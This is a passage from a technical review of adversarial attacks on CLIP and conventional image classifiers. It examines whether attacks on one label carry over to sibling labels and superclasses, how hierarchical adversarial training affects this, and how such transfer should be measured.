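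In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) attacked one ImageNet label at a time. They started with a blank white image and tried 50,000 random changes to individual colour values, keeping only those that raised the target label's score. On OpenCLIP, the kept changes altered about 0.29% of the values, leaving scattered coloured dots on a white image. The target's average score rose from 0.176 to 0.331, above the 0.267 average for real photographs of the class.

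The target ranked first among all 1,000 labels in 94.1% of cases and in the top five in 98.5%. A general rise would not change the order of the labels, so much of the rise must have been specific. The same number of random dots left the target at a median rank of 504, so the rise wasn't a side effect of the dots themselves.

These rankings limit how far the attack could have carried over to siblings. To come first, the target "Irish water spaniel" had to outscore every other breed of dog on the list. Any rise in the siblings' scores was therefore usually too small to overtake the target, but it could still have been large. If "Irish water spaniel" scored 0.33 and another spaniel scored 0.31, a user whose list included the other spaniel but not the target would probably get the other spaniel as the answer. Gupta and colleagues report only the target's score and rank, so readers can't tell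 this case from one in which the other spaniel scored 0.20.

Fort's example of "frog" and "toad" is still the closest thing to a test of one target and its sibling, if the two words count as siblings rather than synonyms. A limited search of the literature up to October 2026 found no repetition of Freiberger and colleagues' held-out test on image encoders released in 2025 or 2026. Gupta and colleagues attacked one recent encoder, DINOv3 from 2025, and the target ranked first in 85.8% of cases. But DINOv3 has no text encoder, so each target was the average embedding of a class's photographs. Those results therefore concern similarity between images, not text labels.

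## Does it carry over between a category and its members?

In a conventional classifier, a successful attack on a superclass such as "canine" always carries over to a base class such as "wolf", but an attack on the base class carries over to the superclass only some of the time. This follows logically because the classifier has no separate output for "canine". Its superclass answer is just the superclass of whichever base class it predicts. An image no longer classified as a canine therefore can't be classified as a wolf, but an image no longer classified as a wolf may be classified as a fox, which is still a canine.

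### Conventional classifiers

*Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Virmaux and colleagues, 2021) measured how often an image assigned to the wrong class still falls in the right superclass. The researchers ran untargeted attacks with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which they divided into animals and vehicles, and on CIFAR-100, which has 20 superclasses of five classes each. With an ordinary network, 80.00% of the misclassified CIFAR-10 images stayed in the right superclass, as did 36.80% of those from CIFAR-100. Chance would give about 50% and 5%. The shares were similar for the network's errors on unaltered images, at 84.46% and 33.71%.

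Ma and colleagues infer that an untargeted attack is no better at causing superclass errors than no attack at all. That is roughly true of each individual error, but an attack causes far more errors. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2022), in *Superclass Adversarial Attack*, measured the effect on superclass accuracy directly, again with a budget of 8/255:

| Images and network | No attack | Attack on the base class | Attack on the superclass |
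|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary training | 87.5% | 26.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 76.5% | 43.1% | 26.1% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 81.7% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 64.2% | 26.1% | 21.5% |

Standard attacks often changed the superclass in Kumano and colleagues' experiments, although the paper says they "cannot cause superclass misclassification". On CIFAR-100, a standard attack lowered the ordinary network's superclass accuracy by 61 points, or 70% of the drop caused by the dedicated superclass attack. The share was 66% for the adversarially trained network and between 85% and 89% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figures are high partly because the superclasses there had only 1.79 members on average, so an image that left its base class often had no other class in the same superclass to move to. The standard attacks also ran until the superclass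 changed, which gave them more chances to succeed.

To succeed, an attack on a superclass must make some outside class score higher than every member. Ma and colleagues' method runs a targeted attack toward one outside class and tries another if that fails. Kumano and colleagues sped this up by starting with the outside classes that already scored highest. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network, trying only the top five targets took 7 minutes instead of 138 and left superclass accuracy at 25.7% instead of 25.4%.

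They also tried to lower all the members' probabilities with a single untargeted attack. Simply adding the members' cross-entropy losses worked badly, because lowering the probability of "wolf" raises the probabilities of other classes, including "fox". An ordinary attack on "wolf" has the same side effect, and its objective doesn't penalize this.

### When the category is a label of its own

The logic is weaker for CLIP because "canine" is a separate label with its own text embedding. CLIP predicts the superclass from one label set and the base class from another, so the two predictions can disagree.

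Suppose CLIP gives a picture of a wolf scores of 0.24 for "canine" and 0.23 for "feline" on one list of labels, and 0.28 for "wolf" and 0.25 for "fox" on another. An attack that lowers both "canine" and "wolf" by 0.02 changes the top label on the first list to "feline" but leaves "wolf" at the top of the second. The two top labels then contradict each other, because a wolf is not a feline.

Dong and colleagues tested transfer in both directions. They made untargeted attacks on the superclass and had the model choose among base classes, then did the reverse. Their comparison models were versions of CLIP that had already gone through adversarial fine-tuning, by one of three methods:

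- TeCoA trains the image encoder so that an attacked image matches its own label's text better than it matches the other labels.
- PMG (called PMG-AFT in the comparison with SAFT) adds a term that keeps the encoder's output close to that of the original CLIP.
- FARE uses no labels, and trains the encoder to give an attacked image nearly the same embedding that the original CLIP gives the unaltered one.

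The results may not hold for standard CLIP, which is far more fragile. Its average accuracy over 15 datasets falls from 64.90% to 2.69% under a direct attack with AutoAttack at a budget of 1/255.

The first test used ImageNet and superclasses one level above the base classes, such as "equine" for horses and zebras. Superclass attacks with budgets from 1/255 to 4/255 also fooled all three models on base classes, and did so more often as the budget grew. Dong and colleagues plot the success rates on an axis from 30% to 80% but don't give the exact numbers.

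These rates probably overstate the attack's effect. A direct attack at 1/255 lowers TeCoA's ImageNet accuracy from 58.69% to 39.07%, so it succeeds on a third of the images TeCoA would otherwise classify correctly. A transferred attack should succeed on fewer, yet the plot's scale starts at 30%. The most likely reason is that the plot counts every misclassified image as a success, including the 41% that TeCoA gets wrong without an attack.

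A second test is easier to interpret because Dong and colleagues report accuracy with and without the attack. They used AutoAttack and averaged over the 15 datasets. For TeCoA, the results were:

| Labels the model chooses among | No attack | Attack on the same level | Attack on the other level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base classes | 52.62% | 37.62% | 46.58% |
| Superclasses | 61.80% | 47.20% | 55.27% |

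Attacking the base classes lowered base-class accuracy by 15.00 points, and attacking the superclasses lowered it by 6.04, or 40% as much. Attacking the superclasses lowered superclass accuracy by 14.60 points, and attacking the base classes lowered it by 6.53, or 45% as much. Transfer was therefore substantial and nearly symmetric, although logically it should be much stronger from superclass to base class.

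### Why the two directions look alike

Transfer from base class to superclass is about what results for conventional classifiers would suggest. The attack lowered accuracy by 15.00 points on the base classes and 6.53 on the superclasses, so a little over half of the images it caused to be assigned the wrong base class were apparently still assigned the right superclass. That falls between Ma and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10.

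The transfer from superclass to base class is weaker than it should be. After the superclass attack, 47.20% of images still had the right superclass and 46.58% had the right base class. If the two answers always agreed, nearly 99% of the images with the right superclass would also have had the right base class, up from 85% before the attack. For that to happen, the attack would have had to change the superclass answer for almost every image that had the right superclass but the wrong base class, while failing on most of the others. A simpler explanation is that the model stopped labelling many images "canine" but still labelled them "wolf", as in the made-up example, although the attack probably does work more easily on images whose base class was already wrong.

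If so, the symmetry is something of a coincidence. Attacks on a base class lose some of their effect because CLIP can classify the image as a sibling class, and attacks on a superclass lose some because CLIP scores the superclass separately. Dong and colleagues could check this by counting the attacked images for which CLIP's base-class and superclass answers disagree.

The experiment also has no unrelated label set for comparison. A shift shared by all labels can't explain these losses, but an attack on "canine" might make the image harder to classify in every respect, even as indoors or outdoors. If superclass attacks also did 40% as much damage as direct attacks when the labels were places or colours, the hierarchy would explain little of the result.

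All these attacks were untargeted, so they show that the scores for the true label and related labels can fall together, but not whether an attack that raises the score for "wolf" on a picture of an airplane also raises the score for "canine".

TeCoA was trained only against attacks on base classes, but it was at least as robust on superclasses. Under direct attack, it kept 76% of its superclass accuracy (47.20 out of 61.80) and 71% of its base-class accuracy. Superclass labels are easier to tell apart, which may account for the difference, but these results don't support Dong and colleagues' argument that training against attacks on base classes fails to protect superclasses.

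### Training against every level at once

Dong and colleagues' remedy is to attack the whole path from "wolf" to "mammal" during training. They arrange the labels in hyperbolic space, which has far more room away from its centre than ordinary space does. This suits a tree, where the number of branches multiplies with each level. Their version, the Poincaré ball, fits the whole space inside a ball of radius 1, and the distance from the centre to a point $v$ is

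$$d(0, v) = 2\,\mathrm{artanh}(\lVert v \rVert)$$

A point halfway to the edge is 1.10 from the centre, a point nine-tenths of the way is 2.94 from it, and a point at 0.99 is 5.29 from it. General labels belong near the centre and specific ones near the edge. The training then works as follows:

1. The text encoder embeds a prompt for each level of a label's path, such as "wolf", "canine", "carnivore" and "mammal". On ImageNet, the paths go up to five levels above the base class.
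2. A mapping moves the embeddings into the ball, and a penalty applies whenever a superclass isn't closer to the centre than its members are.
3. No photograph shows a canine in general, so the method averages. The average of several wolf images stands for "wolf", and the average of "wolf" and "dog" stands for "canine". In hyperbolic space, an average lies closer to the centre than the points that went into it, which puts it at about the right depth.
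4. The attack looks for a single perturbation of each image that raises the loss at all levels together.
5. The training adjusts the image encoder and the final layer of the text encoder to lower that loss again, and the process repeats.

The attack in the fourth step maximizes a weighted sum of the losses:

$$\sum_{l=0}^{L} \omega_l\, \mathcal{L}_l, \qquad \omega_l = 1 - \frac{l}{L+1}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_l$ is the cross-entropy at level $l$, with the base classes at level 0. With five levels of superclasses, the base classes have a weight of 1 and the most general labels a weight of 1/6. The method also perturbs the text embeddings slightly during training. Like this method, SAFT attacks several texts at once, but its texts all describe the same class.

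The argument for hyperbolic space depends on margins. An image's margin is its distance from the nearest wrong label minus its distance from the right one. Dong and colleagues reason that margins are small near the centre of the space and can be very large near the edge, so a perturbation that has to work at several depths becomes more general. They prove that the largest possible margin grows without limit towards the edge.

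However, that limit applies only to an image whose embedding points in exactly the same direction as its label's. CLIP's image and text embeddings are normally far from aligned. For an image with a cosine similarity of 0.27 to the right label and 0.20 to the wrong one, the same formula (with its scaling factors set to 1) gives a margin of at most $\ln(0.80/0.73)$, or about 0.09. Fine-tuning may improve the alignment, but the proof doesn't show that the improvement is large enough.

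### How much the training helps

After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the hierarchical model had the highest average accuracy over the 15 datasets, both with and without an attack. The attack was projected gradient descent with 20 steps and a budget of 1/255. (The figures aren't comparable with those for SAFT, which came from a different training setup.)

| Training method | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
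|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 52.62% | 38.91% |
| PMG | 57.36% | 39.72% |
| FARE | 59.67% | 37.93% |
| AoS | 61.70% | 43.88% |
| Hierarchical, one tree | 62.14% | 44.34% |
| Hierarchical, five trees | 62.49% | 45.39% |

AoS, an earlier method from 2025 by some of the same researchers, uses many altered copies of each image and text. The hierarchical model with one tree leads AoS by only 0.46 points on attacked images. Its clearer advantage is training time, which Dong and colleagues report as 73 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 131 for AoS. Its lead over TeCoA is 5.43 points at a budget of 1/255, but only 1.54 points when they test the same models at 4/255.

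The five-tree version groups the same base classes in several ways, such as by biology, appearance, or how people deal with them (as pets or wild predators). What counts as a superclass is partly a matter of choice, and using several groupings evidently helps a little.

To see how much the superclass attacks contribute, Dong and colleagues kept the rest of the method and changed which labels the training attacks aimed at:

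| Attacks used in training | Unaltered images | Attacked images | Minutes per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base classes only | 60.25% | 41.59% | 70.1 |
| A separate attack for each level | 61.37% | 42.35% | 154.2 |
| One attack on all levels | 62.14% | 44.34% | 73.2 |

Attacking all levels at once added 2.75 points over attacking the base classes alone, about half of the lead over TeCoA. The other half comes from the rest of the method. Separate attacks for each level added only 0.76 points and took more than twice the computation. The benefit seems to come from making one perturbation work against several levels. If the older models were weak only because they had never trained on superclass attacks, separate attacks should have fixed most of that weakness.

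The hierarchy needs to be roughly right. When Dong and colleagues assigned random superclasses to 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, accuracy on attacked ImageNet images fell from 47.81% to 46.41%. At that rate, randomizing all 1,000 would lower it to about 41%, close to TeCoA's 41.48%. This crude extrapolation suggests that the model benefits from the actual relations between labels, not just from having extra labels to train on.

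### Whether it stops the transfer

The accuracy points lost to each attack are a better measure of how much of the attack carries over than the accuracy that remains, because a model that starts with higher accuracy can lose more points and still end up ahead. The losses here are calculated from Dong and colleagues' AutoAttack results. The middle row is a simpler version that trains on superclasses in ordinary (Euclidean) space.

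| Model | Base-class accuracy lost to base-class attacks | Base-class accuracy lost to superclass attacks | Superclass accuracy lost to superclass attacks | Superclass accuracy lost to base-class attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 15.00 | 6.04 | 14.60 | 6.53 |
| Hierarchical, ordinary space | 15.08 | 5.15 | 12.93 | 4.37 |
| Hierarchical, hyperbolic space | 19.42 | −1.20 | 14.55 | 5.28 |

The hyperbolic model loses more base-class accuracy to a direct attack than TeCoA does, but it remains more accurate under attack because it starts 9.52 points higher. Attacks on base classes still lower its superclass accuracy by 5.28 points, somewhat less than TeCoA's drop but more than that of the simpler version in ordinary space.

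The negative number is odd because the superclass attack appears to have improved the hyperbolic model's accuracy. The model classifies 62.14% of unaltered images correctly by base class and 63.34% of images carrying the attack. Dong and colleagues don't comment on this. Their supplement shows another increase when they change how close to the edge of the ball an embedding may go. Of the two other settings reported, the attack raised base-class accuracy by 0.73 points with one and lowered it by 0.65 with the other. Five more elaborate versions in ordinary space all lost between 5.20 and 6.83 points.

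One possible reason is that the model trained on images with perturbations aimed at superclasses as well as base classes, so a picture with a superclass perturbation may resemble its training data more than an unaltered picture does. An evaluation error could also produce such a result, and the published figures can't rule that out.

The training was supposed to make the model respect the hierarchy, but if the figures are correct, an attack on one level can still make its answers at the two levels contradict each other. On images with the superclass attack, the model picks the right superclass 57.13% of the time and the right base class 63.34% of the time. It must therefore get the base class right and the superclass wrong on at least 6.21% of the images, as if it recognised a wolf but not a canine.

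## How should transfer between related labels be measured?

To show that an attack on "wolf" carries over to "fox", an experimenter has to decide how closely the two labels are related, which effect on "fox" to measure, and what to compare that effect with. The experiments described so far made these decisions differently, and several left out the comparison.

### How far apart two labels are

WordNet supports several measures of distance. A small invented tree is enough to compute the common ones:

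- object
  - animal
    - canine: wolf, fox
    - feline: lion
  - artifact
    - vehicle: airplane
    - teapot

Path length counts the links between two labels. From "wolf" to "fox" it is 2, one link up to "canine" and one down. The other two measures use the lowest common ancestor, the most specific category that contains both labels. One takes that ancestor's height, meaning the number of levels from it down to its lowest member. The other, Wu-Palmer similarity, compares the ancestor's depth with the depths of the two labels:

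$$\mathrm{wup}(a,b) = \frac{2\,d(\mathrm{lca}(a,b))}{d(a)+d(b)}$$

Here $d$ is the level counted from the top, where "object" is 1 and "wolf" is 4. A label has a similarity of 1 with itself.

| Pair | Lowest common ancestor | Path length | Ancestor's height | Wu-Palmer similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wolf, canine | canine | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
| wolf, fox | canine | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| wolf, lion | animal | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
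| wolf, teapot | object | 5 | 3 | 0.29 |
| wolf, airplane | object | 6 | 3 | 0.25 |

The height of the lowest common ancestor with "wolf" is the same for "canine" and "fox", so it doesn't distinguish a superclass from a sibling. Path length and Wu-Palmer similarity do, but they also put "airplane" farther from "wolf" than "teapot" is, only because this tree has a level for vehicles and none for kitchenware.

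Wu-Palmer similarity also depends on how many abstract categories sit at the top of the hierarchy. Adding two levels above "object" would raise the similarity of "wolf" and "teapot" from 0.29 to 0.55 without changing the other two measures. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, calculated Wu-Palmer similarity for the pairs among ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Half the values were above 0.4, and even brain coral and jackfruit reached 0.46. About 95% were below 0.7, the cutoff they chose for a close relationship.

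Similarity can also be measured without a tree, by taking the cosine similarity between a language model's embeddings of two labels' names. Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, compared this approach with Wu-Palmer similarity. They took embeddings from CLIP's text encoder and from BERT and TinyLlama, two language models trained only on text. For each ImageNet label, they used each measure to pick the most similar and the least similar of the other labels as targets. They then ran five targeted attacks on three conventional classifiers and recorded how often the classifier predicted the exact target label.

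| Source of similarity | Success with the nearest label | Success with the farthest label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet (Wu-Palmer) | 55.63% | 43.77% | 11.86 |
| CLIP | 55.29% | 39.19% | 16.10 |
| BERT | 47.70% | 40.66% | 7.04 |
| TinyLlama | 45.92% | 39.89% | 6.03 |

CLIP and WordNet were about equally good at finding easy targets, but CLIP was better at finding hard ones. Its farthest labels were at least as hard to reach as WordNet's in all 15 combinations of attack and classifier. Filus and Cruz-Duarte attribute this to ties in WordNet, which gives many distant labels the same similarity, so the "farthest" label can depend on how a sorting algorithm breaks ties. The choice of target mattered only for the weaker attacks, since projected gradient descent reached almost every target.

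These results favour whichever measure best matches how image classifiers confuse classes, which gives CLIP an advantage because it learned from images. But CLIP is a poor measure of relatedness in a test on CLIP itself. If two labels have similar text embeddings, their scores must move together to some extent, by the algebra given earlier for descriptions. Using CLIP's own embeddings to decide which labels are related would therefore build part of the result into the test. WordNet or a separate language model avoids this problem.

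### Which effect to measure

Suppose an attacker alters a picture of an airplane to match "wolf". The scores below are invented.

| Label | Original image | Attacked image | Change | Specific change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wolf (target) | 0.17 | 0.33 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| fox | 0.16 | 0.28 | +0.12 | +0.06 |
| teapot | 0.13 | 0.19 | +0.06 | 0 |
| airplane (true label) | 0.27 | 0.25 | −0.02 | −0.08 |

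The last column removes the general rise, which the experimenter estimates from a set $U$ of unrelated labels:

$$\hat{r}_c = \Delta_c - \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\Delta_u$$

In this example, $U$ contains only "teapot", so the general rise is 0.06, which is half of the rise for "fox". The rise for "fox" is 75% of the target's rise before the correction and 60% after it.

Even so, a user who offers CLIP only the labels "fox" and "airplane" would get "fox" for the attacked image, at odds of about 20 to 1. For the original image, they would have got "airplane" at about 60,000 to 1. The general rise contributed nothing to this reversal. The gap between the two scores moved by 0.14, with 0.06 from the specific rise for "fox" and 0.08 from the specific fall for "airplane". A changed decision therefore depends partly on how well the attack suppressed the true label. If "airplane" had risen as much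 as "teapot", to 0.33, it would still have won. The decision also depends on the label set. With "wolf" on the list, the answer is "wolf", so a test of whether the decision carries over to "fox" has to leave out "wolf", the target label.

A label's rank gives more detail than the classifier's decision and is unaffected by any rise in score that all labels share. Mopuri and colleagues use rank to measure how far an attack demotes the original label, and count an attack as successful only if that label drops out of the top $K$. Under DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest wrong answer, the original label never fell below third place in 10,000 images. Projected gradient descent pushed it much further down. For cross-label transfer, the useful measure would be how far "fox" rises in a long list of labels. But ranks depend on how closely the scores are packed. A score increase of 0.01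 could move a label up hundreds of places in the middle of the list but none near the top.

POI is the share of a class's real photographs that score lower than the attacked image for that class's label. It measures success in search because it compares scores for only one label. Suppose the attacked airplane image scores 0.28 for "fox", higher than 70 of 100 real fox photographs. Its POI for "fox" is then 70%. Another attack that added 0.12 to every label's score would also raise "fox" to 0.28 and give the same POI. But it would raise "airplane" to 0.39, and CLIP would still choose "airplane" with the same probability as before the attack.

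Freiberger and colleagues made an image from random noise to match the titles of ten paintings. In a search for any of those titles, it would rank above the real painting. CLIP used as a classifier could give the image only one of the titles, and the choice would mean little because the image scored 0.54 or 0.55 with every title.

### What to compare the effect with

Unrelated labels are the most important control, and Freiberger and colleagues didn't include them in the test that left out half of each category. A single unrelated label isn't enough. If the experimenter added "kettle" as a second control alongside "teapot" and "kettle" rose by only 0.02, the estimated general rise would drop from 0.06 to 0.04, and the specific rise for "fox" would increase from 0.06 to 0.08. A few dozen unrelated labels from several categories, chosen before the attack, would make the estimate steadier and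 show how much it varies.

The control labels should also be visually unrelated. Mopuri and colleagues found that DeepFool made a classifier confuse brain coral with jackfruit, which are far apart in WordNet but have similar surface patterns. They measured visual similarity by comparing the classifier's final-layer weights for each class. About 95% of label pairs scored below 0.1, while brain coral and jackfruit scored 0.23.

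Measuring how an attack changes an image's scores requires the scores of the unaltered image. These starting scores depend on the image used. Before any attack, a picture of random noise scored between 0.12 and 0.18 with the paintings' titles, often higher than a real painting scored with another painting's title. An experimenter who started from noise and compared the result with mismatched paintings would attribute some of the noise's initial score to the attack.

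Comparing the attack with a random perturbation of the same size shows whether the effect comes from the attack's direction or just from disturbing the image. For a budget of 4/255, the random perturbation could move every pixel value up or down by 4 at random. Gupta and colleagues' random dots served the same purpose.

The attack must also not use the related labels being tested. A cross-entropy attack that includes "fox" as a non-target label suppresses its score, so the test would underestimate transfer. If "fox" is one of several targets, the attack raises its score directly rather than through transfer. Results for held-out labels that share a word with the target need to be reported separately.

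Each attacked image counts as one observation, however many labels the experimenter scores it on. The experiment therefore needs several starting images, random seeds and targets. The targets should come from more than one category, because a result from thirty dog breeds might apply only to dogs.

### Mistakes that happen without an attack

Classifiers confuse related classes even on unaltered images. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (Liang and Davis, 2025) measured the severity of CLIP's mistakes on ImageNet as the height of the lowest common ancestor of the true and predicted labels in a tree 13 levels high. CLIP was wrong on 23.42% of the images, and its mistakes had an average severity of 5.46. Image classifiers trained from scratch on ImageNet made more mistakes with a severity of 7 or above than CLIP did. Prompts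 that compared each class with its neighbours in the tree lowered CLIP's average severity only slightly, to 5.38.

An untargeted attack on CLIP whose errors also averaged 5.46 in severity would show no special tendency to produce related labels. But this average covers only wrong answers, so an attack that added many mild mistakes would lower it while making the classifier worse. Liang and Davis found that one set of prompts reduced average severity in this way, by producing many more small errors. They therefore also report the average over all images, counting correct answers as zero. For standard CLIP, that average was 1.28.

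For some labels, the error rate without an attack is so high that an attack could hardly raise it. Ge, Ren and colleagues report in *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* that CLIP assigned 90% of collie photographs to other dog classes, such as "Shetland sheepdog". A test on collies that ignored this would count CLIP's ordinary mistakes as effects of the attack.

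Attacks on conventional classifiers also tend to land where the classifier was already unsure. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, began with 19,025 images that seven networks all classified correctly. They made 289,244 attacked images that fooled a network other than the one used to make them. In 71.1% of cases, the wrong answer was already among that network's top five labels for the unaltered image. The wrong answers also tended to stay in the original category:

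| Category | Labels in the category | Share expected by chance | Share of wrong answers in the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canine | 130 | 12.9% | 84.6% |
| Bird | 59 | 5.8% | 71.4% |
| Hoofed mammal | 17 | 1.6% | 44.3% |
| Feline | 13 | 1.2% | 51.3% |

The chance figures assume that the wrong answer is equally likely to be any of the other 999 labels. The feline result is more than 40 times the chance level, while the canine result, which looks the most impressive, is only about 7 times. Part of the effect probably comes from the method, because Ozbulak and colleagues stopped an attack once it succeeded, which favours the labels nearest to the original.

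Even these chance figures may be too low, because some attacks send images of every kind to the same few labels. In Mopuri and colleagues' tests, a single perturbation added to 50,000 images led one classifier to use only 17% of its labels. If many of those labels were dogs, dog pictures would often get dog labels for reasons unrelated to their content. A fairer baseline would shuffle the wrong answers among the images and count how many still fell in the right category.

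CLIP rarely mistakes an airplane for a wolf, so a targeted attack that causes this error is better compared with real photographs of wolves. If those photographs also score about 0.05 lower for "fox" than for "wolf", the attacked airplane in the invented example only reproduces the usual difference between the two labels' scores.

### When a wrong answer counts as a success

Zhao, Dang and Larson (2022), in *The Importance of Image Interpretation*, propose that an altered picture of a mug should count as adversarial if a classifier calls it a turnip, but not if it calls it a cup. They applied this rule to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service whose full list of labels they didn't have. For each of 400 images, a human judge compared up to ten returned labels with the true label and the attack's target. An untargeted attack counted as successful only if none of the returned labels was related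 to the true one. A targeted attack counted as successful if any of them was related to the target.

| Service | No label related to the truth, unaltered images | No label related to the truth, strongest attack | Some label related to the target, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 31.50% | 62.50% | 19.25% |
| Label detection | 9.75% | 35.00% | 6.25% |

Object detection failed on 31.5% of the unaltered images, so about half of the attack's apparent success rate reflects failures that occurred without the attack. No unaltered image matched its target, which makes the targeted figures easier to trust.

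Counting related labels as matches lowers the untargeted success rate and raises the targeted one. An attack on a mug that produces "cup" fails as an untargeted attack, while an attack on a turnip that aims for "mug" and produces "cup" succeeds. *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022) goes further with the same Google service, accepting "owl" for a grey owl and either "dog" or "companion dog" for a bulldog. Its attack had a 61% success rate on the bulldog target, which includes any transfer from "bulldog" to the broader category because "dog" counted as a success.

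In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human judge with WordNet. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier's prediction fell outside the label's branch of the WordNet tree, so calling a great white shark a tiger shark didn't count. To set the boundary, they removed overly broad categories by hand and then took the lowest remaining category on each path. They also generated an unattacked version of every attacked image and required the classifier to label it correctly, which excluded mistakes it made without an attack.

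With one network used to make the attacks, Hu and colleagues' method succeeded 62.0% of the time on exact labels and 47.9% under the branch rule. This drop of about 14 points doesn't measure how much of the original success came from relatives such as the tiger shark, because they generated new images for the second test. One rival method improved from 58.8% to 63.7%, and a stricter rule can't raise the success rate on the same images, so the difference between the two tests reflects changes in the attacks as well as in the counting.

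The argument against all such rules is that mistaking a label for a close relative can be more dangerous than mistaking it for an unrelated one. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025), which studies attacks that use written words, counts every misclassification because reading one road sign as another could cause harm. Zhao and colleagues accept that the boundary depends on the use. Someone who wants to hide that a photo shows the inside of their home gains nothing if a classifier changes "bedroom" to "living room". In another of their examples, the service no longer recognised an espresso but still returned "tableware", which is a success only if the attacker needed to hide just the coffee.

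These rules are meant to measure harm, and they measure cross-label transfer poorly because they either discard the answer "cup" or merge it with "mug". A study of transfer should report separately how often the model predicted the target, a label related to the target, a label related to the true label, or something else. Readers can then apply the definition of success that suits their case.

### WordNet's limits

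WordNet contains many scholarly words that seldom appear in captions, such as "anthozoan" and "coelenterate". An attack on "brain coral" might fail to raise the score for "anthozoan" because CLIP had barely encountered the word. Ge and colleagues estimated how common a word is by measuring how much the length of its unscaled text embedding varies across templates. The variance was 0.118 for "anthozoan" and 0.724 for "workplace". Removing the 60% of WordNet's entries with the lowest variance left their classification method's accuracy unchanged at 68.52%, so an experimenter could probably drop such words without losing much.

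The levels of the WordNet tree are also uneven. Ge and colleagues found that 350 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels have narrower terms below them in WordNet. A "base class" in one experiment may therefore be as broad as a superclass in another, and a path length of 2 can separate near-identical breeds or quite different objects. Liang and Davis removed some of the most abstract categories by hand, including "matter" and "whole", before measuring. Such editing is reasonable, but it changes the distances, so two studies that use WordNet may not be using the same tree.

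Ambiguous words cause a different kind of error. A crane can be a bird or a machine, and WordNet gives each meaning its own entry, but CLIP's text encoder produces one embedding for "a photo of a crane". An attack on the bird might appear to transfer to construction equipment. Some ImageNet labels also don't match their pictures. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but the photographs show sunglasses. Liang and Davis left out that label and "projectile", whose pictures overlap with those of "missile".

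## Why do related labels rise together?

Labels with similar meanings tend to have similar text embeddings, so moving an image's embedding towards one of them moves it towards the others too. A short calculation shows how far the embedding must move before a related label becomes the top prediction, and why the scores of unrelated labels may also rise.

### How far the image has to move

Let $u$ be the image's embedding and $t_j$ the text embedding of label $j$, each with length 1. In the simplest account, the attack adds to $u$ some amount $a$ of the target's text embedding, $t_c$. The score of label $j$ becomes

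$$s_j(a) = \frac{u\cdot t_j + a\,(t_c\cdot t_j)}{\lVert u + a\,t_c\rVert}$$

The bottom of the fraction is the length of the new embedding. It is the same for every label, so it doesn't affect their order. Label $j$ overtakes the original label $o$ once

$$a > \frac{u\cdot t_o - u\cdot t_j}{t_c\cdot t_j - t_c\cdot t_o}$$

The numerator is the original label's initial lead over label $j$, and the denominator is the rate at which label $j$ gains on it. That rate depends only on the texts. If label $j$ is no closer to the target than the original label is, the rate is zero or negative and label $j$ never catches up.

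Suppose a picture of an airplane scores 0.27 for "airplane" and an attacker perturbs it towards "wolf". The text embeddings of "wolf" and "airplane" have a similarity of 0.65. These numbers are invented.

| Label | Similarity to "wolf" | Starting score | Overtakes "airplane" at |
|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | 1.00 | 0.18 | a = 0.26 |
| a synonym of "wolf" | 0.95 | 0.17 | a = 0.33 |
| fox | 0.85 | 0.17 | a = 0.50 |
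| a long description of a wolf | 0.75 | 0.17 | a = 1.00 |
| teapot | 0.65 | 0.13 | never |

Between 0.26 and 0.50, the attack works on "wolf", but CLIP still answers "airplane" when offered only "fox" and "airplane". An attacker who stops once "wolf" reaches 90% probability against "airplane" stops at about 0.33. When "fox" overtakes "airplane" at 0.50, the odds of "wolf" against "airplane" are about 1,200 to 1. Transfer to a sibling label therefore changes the answer only if the attack continues well past the point where it succeeds on its own target, so an attack with a reported confidence of 99.9% could change the sibling's result when one at 90% does not.

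The same algebra covers attacks that lower a score, with a minus sign in front of $a$. Suppose a photo of a wolf scores 0.28 for "wolf", 0.25 for "fox" and 0.15 for "airplane". Moving it away from "wolf" makes "fox" the top label at $a = 0.20$, because "fox" starts close behind. But "fox" also falls faster than "airplane", which becomes the top label at $a = 0.50$. A weak attack therefore changes the label to a sibling in the correct superclass, while a strong one changes it to a label outside that superclass.

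### Three parts of a text embedding

In the airplane example, even the score for "airplane" rises, from 0.27 to 0.50 at $a = 0.50$. To see why, it helps to split each text embedding into three parts:

$$t_j = m + k_j + e_j$$

Here $m$ is the average of all the labels' embeddings, $k_j$ is what the label's category adds to it, and $e_j$ is what remains for the label itself. If the parts are at right angles to one another, the similarity of two labels is the sum of the squared lengths of the parts they share. The numbers above correspond to squared lengths of 0.65 for the shared mean, 0.20 for the category and 0.15 for the label. Each unit of $a$ then adds the following, before the division by the new length:

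| Label | From the shared mean | From the category | From the label itself | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| fox | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.85 |
| airplane | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |

The shared mean produces the general rise, and the category and label parts produce the specific rise. In this example, about three-quarters of the rise for "fox" is unrelated to foxes being canines.

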